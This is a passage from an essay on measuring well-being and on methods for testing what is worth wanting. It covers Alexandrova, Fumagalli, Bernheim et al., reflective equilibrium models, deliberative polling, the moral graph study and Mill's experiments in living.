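| Hours a day at −1 | 12 | 6 |
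| Experienced utility per day | 8 − 12 = −4 | 20 − 6 = 14 |
| Life satisfaction, out of 10 | 8 | 5 |

Accountancy is better for her by the first measure and painting by the second. A list of goods wouldn't settle which is better for her, because painting gives her more achievement and accountancy gives her more security, and someone has to decide how much achievement and security are each worth.

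Researchers could check the figures, and might find that she exaggerates her misery. But if the figures are accurate, following her for another ten years or studying thousands of other painters would only make researchers more certain that painting makes her feel worse and rate her life more highly. Both findings can be true, so more evidence for each doesn't help to choose between the two measures. Seeing which measure better predicts something else, such as how long people live, wouldn't help either, unless we already knew that this other thing was a better guide to how good her life was.

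Better data can sometimes remove a conflict. In 2010 Kahneman and Angus Deaton reported that richer Americans rated their lives more highly, but that daily feelings stopped improving at an income of about $75,000 a year. In 2023 Matthew Killingsworth, Kahneman and Barbara Mellers found that for most people feelings keep improving above that income, and level off only among the unhappiest. This narrowed the gap between the two measures, but the finding is not a reason to prefer either measure where they still disagree.

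### Mixed claims

Alexandrova, in *Can the science of well-being be objective?*, calls a hypothesis a "mixed claim" if it meets two conditions:

1. It is an empirical hypothesis about a cause or a statistical relation.
2. The definition of at least one of its variables presupposes a value judgement, which may be moral, political, aesthetic or about what is good for a person.

One of her examples comes from the psychologist Ed Diener and colleagues, who claimed in 2008 that long commutes go with lower well-being. Anyone can measure a commute in minutes, but to measure well-being a researcher has to take a view on what it is. A man who sits in traffic so that his children can have a garden may feel worse every morning and still be more satisfied with his life. The claim could therefore be true of feelings and false of life satisfaction. (Researchers also have to rule out ordinary mistakes,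 such as overlooking that gloomy people may take jobs further from home.)

The philosopher Ernest Nagel had suggested in 1961 how scientists could avoid such judgements. On his advice, a psychologist would claim only that *if* well-being is life satisfaction, long commutes lower it. She can assert this without believing that well-being is life satisfaction. Alexandrova objects that the psychologist must still choose which conditional claims to study. She can't adopt the public's idea of well-being, because members of the public disagree, and she can't cover every idea, since some people think that well-being is knowledge of God. But Nagel could answer that this is just a choice of topic, like the decision to study commuting.

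Alexandrova's other objection, which is harder to answer, is that value judgements come up throughout the research, and scientists learn things that help them make those judgements well. For example, developmental psychologists came to see attachment to a carer as crucial to a child's well-being partly because they knew what had happened to orphans in institutions. The psychologists learned about value from facts, but they must already have thought that what happened to the orphans was bad, which is a value judgement, though one that nearly everyone shares.

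She recognises two dangers in mixed claims. Researchers may fail to notice their own value judgements, like the Treasury economist who told a British civil servant that cost-benefit analysis "is what evaluation means". They may also impose a view of well-being that the people they study have good reason to reject. To guard against these dangers, she proposes three rules:

1. State the value judgements behind a measure, and acknowledge the alternatives.
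2. Check whether the finding holds on all the competing views of well-being. If it does, nobody needs to settle which view is right.
3. If it doesn't, let the people concerned deliberate about which measure to use. They should include scholars of well-being, the researchers, the officials who will use the results and a representative sample of the people affected.

Her example of the third rule is a consultation that the UK Office for National Statistics held between 2010 and 2012. The office published possible measures of national well-being and asked people whether anything was missing. The final list included happiness, life satisfaction and a sense of meaning, along with life expectancy and education. But including everything only postpones the disagreement, because a minister who can improve either life expectancy or happiness still has to weigh one against the other.

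One could object that these rules still let researchers' values into their results. Alexandrova accepts that values rule out some findings in advance. If a researcher defines well-being as pleasant feeling, she can't discover that a tortured artist is doing well, however much the artist loves her life. But Alexandrova thinks researchers' values should play no further part once they have settled on a measure. A psychologist who hates commuting might still find that it does no harm. This seems a good defence against the charge of wishful thinking, although it leaves open whether the measure was the right one.

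Consulting the public doesn't show what is good for the painter either, since a majority could be wrong about it. Alexandrova writes in *Can the science of well-being be value free?* that the field's legitimacy depends on making value judgements openly and with the relevant people, not on getting well-being "right". That is a reasonable standard for official statistics, but a prescriptive science would need more, because its practitioners would claim to know what is worth wanting.

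### Who should define well-being?

In *A Reformed Division of Labor for the Science of Well-Being*, Fumagalli (2022) criticises three views of how philosophers and scientists should share the work.

On the first approach, philosophers work out what well-being is and scientists then devise ways to measure it. But philosophers have disagreed about well-being for thousands of years, and their theories often involve things that are hard to measure, such as what a person would want if she were fully informed. Some critics add that no single theory could fit both a sick child and a healthy adult.

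On the second view, scientists start with measurements. They check whether scores on a questionnaire rise and fall with other things in the ways they predicted, and keep the questionnaires that pass. But measures of the painter's feelings and of her life satisfaction could both pass such tests. Fumagalli also argues that these tests can't show that a high score is worth having. The U-index, a measure proposed by Kahneman and Alan Krueger, is the share of time a person spends in an unpleasant state. The painter's U-index is 75%, up from about 38% when she was an accountant. Fumagalli points out that very few people think their well-being consists only in having more pleasant states and fewer unpleasant ones.

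The third view is that philosophers and scientists should adjust theories and measures together until they fit. A review of Alexandrova's book *A Philosophy for the Science of Well-Being* describes her position as this kind of reflective equilibrium. Its defenders compare it with the history of temperature, in which scientists improved their thermometers and their theories of heat together. Fumagalli replies that they haven't explained which theories and findings to include or what to do when these conflict. Economists and psychologists might each reach a stable fit and still disagree. He also thinks the comparison with temperature leaves out the hardest part of studying well-being, which is showing that what is measured is good, since nobody has to show this about a high temperature.

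His own proposal keeps the first view's division of labour but borrows from the third. Philosophers should provide general theories that are useful to scientists, and scientists should base their measures on these theories, sometimes using more than one at once. Disagreement between theories often does no harm. Some philosophers think health is good because it leads to pleasant experiences, and others because people want it, but both can support a vaccination programme. The ease of measuring something may affect which measure researchers use, but not what well-being is. For example, it is easier to find out what people want now than what they would want if they were better informed, but that is no reason to think their current wants are a better guide to what is good for them.

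This last point seems right, since it would be a strange coincidence if well-being were simply what can be asked about in 30 seconds. But Fumagalli's position is unclear, because he denies that empirical research bears directly on how to define well-being, yet wants definitions that fit the best empirical findings. His proposal also works best where the theories already agree. When a policy trades health for happiness, or someone has to advise the painter, the theories give different answers. Fumagalli admits that such trade-offs are difficult and replies that the rival views have the same problem, which is true but doesn't settle what to advise the painter.

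### Combining choices with self-reports

Economists might hope to avoid these disputes by letting people's choices determine how much each feeling matters. Bernheim, Kim and Taubinsky (2024), in *Welfare and the Act of Choosing*, combine choices with reports of feelings because they think neither is enough alone.

Their objection to relying on choices is that people may care about the experience of choosing. Imagine a woman who always splits money equally with a friend because she would feel guilty if she didn't. She would love someone else to give her all of it. Her choices can't reveal this, because even if she could ask someone else to decide, she would feel guilty about asking.

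The problem is general. Let U(X, x) be how well off a person is when she picks x from the menu X, and let W(X) be any amount that depends only on the menu. Since W(X) is the same whichever option she picks, she will make the same choices whether her welfare is U(X, x) or U(X, x) + W(X). But W(X) could make one menu far worse for her than another, so her choices from each menu don't reveal which menu would be better for her.

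Reports of happiness have a different problem, which is that the researcher's choice of word can affect how people weigh their feelings. Suppose a man rates his hunger at 3 and his tiredness at 6, where higher numbers are better, and nothing else matters to him. Asked how happy he is, he answers 4, which is the average if hunger counts double. Asked how satisfied he is, he answers 5, which is the average if tiredness counts double. The authors see no reason to think that either word gives the right weights.

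They first ask people what feelings each option produces, then use people's choices to estimate how much each feeling matters to them, and finally apply these weights to the feelings people report when somebody else decides. In the main experiment, 2,365 people divided small sums with a partner, choosing, for example, between taking $2 each and keeping $4 while the partner got nothing. In other rounds, a computer picked the split. Participants rated their guilt, pride, happiness, overall satisfaction, satisfaction with the money, and sense of fairness and unfairness.

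Happiness and overall satisfaction were strongly related to what people chose, but guilt, unfairness and satisfaction with the money still made a difference after the researchers controlled for both. People also did better by this measure when the computer chose for them, a benefit worth an average of $1.03 for the more selfish split and $0.37 for the fairer one. A planner who copied people's choices would therefore overestimate how much they gain from a fairer split.

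The same problem could affect larger decisions. In surveys, people reported that unpleasant emotions made them avoid spending time on decisions about their finances, health and careers. The worker with the blank pension form may be avoiding her decision for the same reason. If so, she might be glad for someone else to choose 8% for her, even though she would never choose it herself.

The experiment is good evidence that choices and happiness ratings can both miss things people care about. Whether they mismeasure *welfare* depends on two further premises: that a person is better off when she gets what she wants, and that people ultimately want only certain states of mind. A hedonist could reject the first and say that people who give up happiness to avoid guilt are choosing badly. The painter might reject the second. If she wants to make good paintings, and not just to feel proud of them,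 a list of her feelings leaves out her reason for painting. Bernheim and colleagues acknowledge that their view of welfare is controversial, and add that every other view is too.

### Does life satisfaction let people set their own standard?

Asking people how satisfied they are with their lives seems to avoid imposing a theory of well-being, because the painter can answer by whatever standard she likes. She can count her paintings and ignore her bad moods. Plant distinguishes between using such answers to measure well-being and the theory that well-being *consists* in judging that your life is going well. He rejects the theory, though he finds it attractive because it lets people decide what makes their lives go well.

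He argues that it is really a form of desire theory that counts only people's desires about their lives as a whole. He thinks you can judge how your life is going only by comparing it with how you want it to go. If this is right, a psychologist who treats life satisfaction as well-being itself has adopted a contested philosophical theory, even though no such theory appears in the questionnaire.

Plant first objects that the theory would make a perfect life too easy to get. If your life goes as well as you judge it to, you can make it perfect by deciding that it is. He reports that he has done this himself, as an easy precaution. Defenders sometimes require the judgement to be well informed and free from manipulation, but a well-informed person could still decide that her life is perfect because two is a prime number. A government that accepted the theory might also find it cheaper to persuade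 people to rate their lives more highly than to improve their incomes or health.

People can decide what number to give in a survey, but it is less clear that they can decide what to believe about their lives. The painter probably couldn't talk herself into a sincere 10 by thinking about prime numbers. But people do lower their standards when they can't get what they want, as the fox did with the grapes. Their satisfaction may then rise though nothing else has improved, so a milder form of the objection still holds.

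His second objection is that many creatures can't judge their lives as a whole. On this theory, setting fire to a dog would not reduce its well-being, because it never had any. If well-being were instead pleasant feeling for dogs and life satisfaction for people, then the well-being of our first ancestor who could judge its life would have been a completely different thing from its parents' well-being, although their minds were almost the same. It is also hard to see why pleasure should matter in itself for dogs but not for us.

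The philosopher Dan Haybron has a more practical worry, which is that most people have no settled way of adding up the good and bad in their lives, so the total they report is partly arbitrary. Plant answers that if people are the authorities on their own lives, they can add things up however they like. That may defend the theory, but it makes the measure harder to use. If two people both answer 7 but one has much higher standards, a researcher can't tell from their answers whether their lives are going equally well by any shared standard.

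Plant still thinks the question is useful. The answers are cheap to collect, and a government may owe some respect to people's own views of a good life, even when those views are mistaken. He is sympathetic to hedonism, but he expects life satisfaction to be a reasonable guide to well-being on most theories, because philosophers tend to agree about which lives are better even when they disagree about what well-being is. They would disagree about the painter's life, though, and a hedonist would have to treat her 8 out of 10 as misleading.

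## Methods for testing what is worth wanting

Suppose a hedonist and the painter agree about how she feels and how she rates her life, but disagree about whether she should go on painting. Another survey won't settle their disagreement. Astronomers who disagree about a planet's path can use observations and a theory of gravity to predict where it will be, and they learn they were wrong if it turns up somewhere else. A prescriptive science would also need data, a theory and a way to discover its mistakes. Four existing methods offer candidates for each.

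### Helping a client to choose

*Decision Making* (1988), by David Bell, Howard Raiffa and Amos Tversky, divides the study of decisions into three parts. Descriptive researchers study how people actually decide, and test their theories against behaviour. Normative theorists work out how an ideally rational person would decide, and defend their principles by argument. Prescriptive researchers, including decision analysts, try to help real people with limited time and patience make hard choices better. They test their methods by checking whether people do decide better with them.

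Suppose a doctor is choosing between three jobs. An analyst first asks what she wants from a job and why, to separate her ends from her means. This takes some prompting. Samuel Bond, Kurt Carlson and Ralph Keeney found in 2008 that people who listed their objectives for a decision left out nearly half of those they later recognised as relevant, and considered the missing ones almost as important as those they had listed.

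The doctor decides that her objectives are interesting cases, income and time at home. For each objective, she and the analyst score the worst job 0 and the best 100.

| Job | Interesting cases | Income | Gets home |
|---|---|---|---|
| City hospital | 100 | £110,000 (100) | 9 pm (0) |
| Small clinic | 80 | £80,000 (40) | 6 pm (60) |
| Teaching | 0 | £60,000 (0) | 4 pm (100) |

The analyst then asks her to imagine a job that is as bad as the worst of the three in every respect, and to say what she would improve first. She would first change the time she gets home from 9 pm to 4 pm, so that improvement gets 100 points. She thinks going from the dullest cases to the most interesting is worth 60 points and the extra £50,000 a year is worth 40. Dividing by the total of 200 gives weights of 0.5 for time, 0.3 for cases and 0.2 for income. The clinic scores 0.3 × 80 + 0.2 × 40 + 0.5 × 60 = 62, and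 the other jobs score 50 each.

Before recommending the clinic, the analyst checks what these weights imply. If every hour counts equally and so does every pound, she should be willing to give up £25,000 a year to get home an hour earlier. Suppose she calls this absurd and says she would give up at most £10,000. Five hours are then worth £50,000 to her, so time should get 40 points, the same as income. With that change, the hospital scores 71 and the clinic 63.

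The data here are the doctor's answers, and the theory is the rule for combining them. She can discover that two of her answers conflict, that she forgot an objective, or that the clinic's doctors really get home at eight. But if she gives consistent answers and cares very little about seeing her children, the analyst has no way to show that she should care more, because the method takes her ends as given. Her own ends are also the standard for testing whether the analysis helped her.

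### Adjusting principles and judgements

Philosophers more often use reflective equilibrium, in which they adjust principles and judgements about cases to fit each other. Nelson Goodman first proposed the method to justify rules of inference (Beisbart and Brun, 2024, *Is there a defensible conception of reflective equilibrium?*). He thought we should change a rule if it leads to an inference we can't accept, and reject an inference if it breaks a rule we won't give up. John Rawls named the method and used it in ethics.

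The data are what Rawls called considered judgements. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, these are judgements that people make when they are reasonably well informed, are not upset or frightened, and have nothing to gain from a particular answer. The theory is a set of principles that accounts for the judgements. Suppose a woman called Ruth starts with a principle and two judgements:

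- The more someone enjoys his life, the better it is for him.
- It is bad for a man if his wife secretly despises him, even if he never finds out and enjoys his marriage.
- Her cousin is wasting his weekends by writing down train numbers, although he loves doing it.

Both judgements conflict with the principle. Ruth is surer about the husband than about the principle, so she amends the principle to say that enjoyment makes a life better unless it depends on a false belief about what the person is enjoying. The amended principle still implies that the weekends are good for her cousin, whose enjoyment of trains doesn't depend on a false belief. She considers adding that a hobby must produce something useful, but that would also rule out listening to music, which she thinks is clearly worthwhile. She then notices that she had mostly been imagining how bored she would be on the platform, and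 drops her judgement about her cousin.

So far Ruth has used only her own opinions. In *wide* reflective equilibrium, which Rawls and Norman Daniels recommended, she would also consider rival principles, the arguments for them, and relevant findings from psychology and economics. For example, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a study in which the order and wording of moral cases affected the judgements of professional philosophers, and neither expertise nor reflection reduced the effect. If Ruth learned that her opinion of the marriage depended on which case she heard first, she would have reason to trust it less. Daniels added that a background theory should have support beyond the judgements it is supposed to back up, since otherwise Ruth would be counting the same judgement twice.

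#### Do people end up in the same place?

Ruth could also have kept her original principle and decided that the deceived husband is doing fine. If her brother does this, both may reach equilibrium and still disagree.

It was hard to say how often this would happen, because nobody had stated the method exactly enough to test. Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equlibrium Precise*, turned it into a model that a computer can run. An imaginary person has a set of commitments and a theory, and gives each combination of the two a score:

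score = a × account + s × systematicity + f × faithfulness

Account measures how closely the theory's implications match her commitments. Systematicity is higher when more follows from fewer principles, and faithfulness is higher when she keeps more of the commitments she started with. The weights a, s and f add up to 1. She chooses the theory that scores best with her present commitments, then the commitments that score best with that theory, and repeats this until neither changes.

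Beisbart and colleagues proved that the process always stops and never lowers the score, but it can end in different results. In one of their examples, two rival principles each fit part of what the person starts with, and the person ends up with one or the other depending on how a tie is broken. The result also depends on the weights, and it is unclear how those should be set. Ruth and her brother might differ only in how much they mind giving up an opinion they started with.

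In later simulations with this model, pairs of imaginary people started from random commitments. When each person in a pair could reach only one full equilibrium, the two reached the same one about a quarter of the time. The share of pairs whose views could be combined without contradiction rose from 7% before reflection to 31% after it, so most pairs still disagreed.

A rival model gives less reason for optimism about agreement. In *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023) modeled ten imaginary people who consider cases one at a time. When a case conflicts with someone's rule, she can change the rule, apply it more loosely or strictly, ignore her intuition, or leave the case for later. When the ten had little in common at the start, they reached close to ten different equilibria. Even those who began with the same rule drifted apart, and they drifted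 further when they had more intuitions, because every conflict gave them another choice to make. They came close to agreement only when they also shared other things, including their habits for resolving conflicts and the order in which they considered the cases.

This model may exaggerate how much the order matters, because the people in it can't change their minds about a case they have already accepted or rejected. Ruth changed her mind about the trains. The imaginary people also never talk to each other, and Baumgaertner and Lassiter suspect that real communities rely on conversation to reach agreement. Both models are very simple, and neither can show which of two equilibria is right.

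#### Tidy prejudice

People who began with the same prejudice could converge on the same view and still be wrong. Suppose someone grew up believing that the best life for anyone born poor is to serve the rich. They could find principles to match, and perhaps a theory of human nature to support them. Richard Brandt objected that being confident of a moral belief is no reason to think it credible, so adjusting beliefs and principles until they fit together might produce a coherent fiction.

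Defenders reply that logic and science have no outside check either. Nobody can justify the rules of logic without using some of them, and a scientist who won't give up creationism can follow the usual procedures and still reach unreasonable conclusions. This is a good answer to anyone who demands that ethics start from nothing. But the creationist's colleagues can dig up fossils, and he can't control what they find, whereas Ruth supplies her own data and can drop a judgement when it becomes inconvenient.

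Work on language models shows when coherence can be expected to help. Researchers have made models more accurate by getting their answers to fit together, without telling them which answers are right. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) explains this with a theorem that the method should succeed when the starting model is already a good approximation to whatever produces the correct answers. Researchers can test this against an answer key, but there is none for good lives, so Ruth can't check in the same way whether her starting judgements were good enough for the adjusting to improve them.

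Someone examining her own values can discover particular mistakes. A new case may show her that her principle has an implication she can't believe, or a psychologist may show her that one of her judgements has a suspicious origin. If her brother disagrees with her, they can find where their reasoning diverged and ask who made the better choice there. But if every judgement she would use to criticise the others is wrong in the same way, she may never notice.

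### Asking people to decide together

Other people may notice what a person misses on her own. In a deliberative poll, a method that the political scientist James Fishkin devised in 1988, the organisers survey a random sample of the public and give them balanced briefing material. The participants then meet to discuss the issues in small groups and question experts, and the organisers survey them again at the end.

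In September 2019, more than 500 American voters spent a long weekend in Texas discussing immigration, the economy and three other issues. Fishkin, Siu and colleagues describe the results in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (2021). One proposal was to make undocumented immigrants return to their home countries before applying to live in the United States. Republicans' support for it fell from 79% to 40%. Democrats' support for some of their own party's more expensive proposals also fell. A control group who stayed at home answered the same questions, so that week's news is unlikely to explain the changes.

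It is harder to tell whether people changed their minds about what is worth wanting. A Republican might have learned that the proposal would cost more than he thought, which would change his view of a means. He might have come to care more about the immigrants, which would be a change in his ends. Or he might have wanted to be polite to the people at his table. Organisers could learn more by asking people to rank their goals as well as the policies, and by giving a second panel different briefing material. If the second panel moved the other way, that would be good evidence that the briefing had caused the shift, and at least one panel's conclusion would be unreliable.

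#### The moral graph

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, asked 500 Americans about values directly to find a way of deciding how AI models should respond to difficult requests. The sample was representative in age, sex and politics. Each participant picked one of three requests, which came from a Christian girl considering an abortion, a parent whose son won't do his homework, and someone asking what weapons the rioters of 6 January 2021 had used.

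A chatbot based on GPT-4 first interviewed each person about what the response should take into account. It asked what they paid attention to when making similar choices themselves, and summarised their answers on a "values card". The researchers then merged duplicates, which left 85 values.

GPT-4 then wrote stories about imaginary people who moved from one value to another, and participants said whether each person had become wiser. In one story, a person who wanted to instil discipline realises that the underlying aim was a sense of achievement, and that curiosity is a better way to get it. When most participants agreed that a move made someone wiser in a given situation, the researchers drew an arrow from the first value to the second. The resulting "moral graph" had 100 arrows and only one small cycle.

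Two similar figures from this study are easy to misread. The first, that 89.1% of participants felt the process represented them well, measures satisfaction. For the second, the researchers showed people their own value beside one that others had voted wiser and one that others had voted less wise, and 89% said their value had ended up in a fair position. In an appendix, Klingefjord and colleagues describe this 89% as people who endorsed the wiser value ahead of their own. That is a much stronger claim, because someone can accept the result as fair and still believe their own value is wiser than the one voted above it.

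Neither figure shows that the winning values are wiser, or that anyone went on to live by them. The stories are a particular problem because the researchers had GPT-4 write them to make each move look like a gain in wisdom, and they acknowledge that a convincing story might sway people. They could test for this by writing equally convincing stories in the opposite direction, much as Nielsen and Rehbeck tested people's support for axioms by also offering them the opposites. If participants also thought that a person who moved from curiosity to discipline had become wiser, the arrow from discipline to curiosity would be very weak evidence that curiosity is the wiser value.

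The interviews can also miss what people think. One participant's card said that ChatGPT should help users adhere to their religious beliefs. She objected that she couldn't encourage anyone to follow a false religion, and in the end accepted the card "only with fellow Christians". The chatbot thanked her for submitting the card, but the card doesn't include that limit.

The moral graph is an early example of what *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) calls "thick models of value". Rankings of options leave out people's reasons, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues had argued earlier, and lists of written principles can include slogans and policies as well as values. A thick model would limit what counts as a value, to exclude addictions and passing fashions, and would record how one value supports another, but it would leave open which values people should hold.

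Edelman and colleagues admit that such models are still mostly theoretical. They also criticise economists for needing outside judgements to decide which preferences to correct, but their own approach seems to need such judgements too, because someone has to say when a change of values is growth and when it is the result of pressure. They want to base that distinction on philosophical accounts of moral learning, which is reasonable, but a prescriptive science would have to defend those accounts.

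Members of a panel can discover they were wrong when someone raises a fact or reason they had missed, and later panels can correct earlier ones. But a panel can't easily discover a mistake that all its members share. Klingefjord and colleagues suggest that some people's votes may reflect special knowledge. In the abortion case, "informed autonomy" was the most common value among participants who had had or considered an abortion, and it rose towards the top as the researchers counted more votes. They treat this as a sign that the method finds expertise. This assumes that people learn what matters by living through a situation, an old idea that can be tried more directly.

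### Trying it out

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that people should be free to try different "experiments of living", so that "the worth of different modes of life should be proved practically". The data from these experiments would be the experience of people who adopt a value and live by it. A theory of what makes a life good should explain why some of these lives go well and others badly.

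Elizabeth Anderson, in *John Stuart Mill and Experiments in Living* (1991), takes Mill's youth as an example. His father raised him to follow the principles of Jeremy Bentham, who held that pleasures differ only in amount, and to devote himself to reforms that would increase everyone's happiness. In 1826, when he was twenty, Mill asked himself whether he would be happy if all those reforms came about at once. He realised he would not, and fell into a long depression. He recovered partly by reading Wordsworth's poetry. Anderson argues that Mill could not use Bentham's theory to explain his breakdown or to work out how to recover from it, and that Mill's later theory, which holds that some kinds of pleasure are better than others, did better on both counts.

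A follower of Bentham could reply that Mill had only discovered a new cause of pleasure. If poetry cheers people up and thinking constantly about reform does not, they should read more poetry, and pleasure can still be the only thing worth wanting for its own sake. Overwork might also explain the depression. Mill's experience seems to be strong evidence against the way of life he had been taught and weaker evidence against the theory behind it. But scientists often have a similar problem, since they can usually save a theory from one bad result by changing another assumption. If many people tried to live by a theory and its defenders needed a new excuse each time, it would become reasonable to give up the theory.

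Social scientists could collect many more such cases. They would have to look for people who gave up a value, since those who still live by it are more likely to be the ones it suited. They would also have to allow for the possibility that people who chose differently were different to begin with. The economist Steven Levitt addressed this second problem in *Heads or Tails* (2021) by inviting people who couldn't decide whether to make a change, such as leaving a job or a partner, to toss a virtual coin for advice. People whose toss came up for change were more likely to make it, and six months later they were happier on average than those whose toss came up for staying as they were. Because the toss was random, this is better evidence than comparing people who left with people who stayed. But it applies only to people undecided enough to toss a coin, and it measures happiness, which may not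 be what someone who left her job to finish a novel wanted most.

Deciding who should judge the result is also hard. Someone who joins a monastery may come to love silence, and by her new standards the experiment succeeded. Her old friends may think she has merely got used to it. The verdict is more convincing when it goes against the person's original values. Mill had strong reasons to want Bentham's way of life to work, and parents in the kibbutzim who moved their children back home had once hoped that communal child-rearing would succeed. Disappointments like these are probably the closest equivalent to an observation that contradicts a scientific prediction, because people can't simply decide to be satisfied. But people can still disagree about whether dissatisfaction shows that the value was wrong.

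### What would count as a mistake

| Method | Data | Theory | How someone could find out she was wrong | What she could easily miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision analysis | A client's answers about her objectives | A rule for combining them | Two answers conflict, or an option turns out differently from what she expected | That her ends are not worth having |
| Reflective equilibrium | Considered judgements | Principles and background theories | A principle implies something she can't believe, or a judgement has a suspicious origin | A prejudice that runs through all her judgements |
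| Public deliberation | Opinions after discussion | The reasons that members give one another | Someone raises a point she had missed, or another panel disagrees | A mistake that everyone in the room shares |
| Experiments in living | The experience of people who adopt a value | An account of why some lives go well | People who wanted it to work find that it doesn't | That people have merely got used to it |

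The methods can also correct one another. Suppose the doctor takes the hospital job and is miserable after a year, although the cases are as interesting as she hoped and she gets home at nine, as she expected. She predicted the facts of the job correctly, so her mistake was most likely the weight she gave to time at home. The analyst could not have found that mistake by checking her answers, because they were consistent. Her misery doesn't prove that the weight was wrong, since she might think treating difficult cases is worth the misery. If so, she could ask whether she would say the same about a friend in her position, and whether doctors who stayed in such jobs for twenty years still agree.
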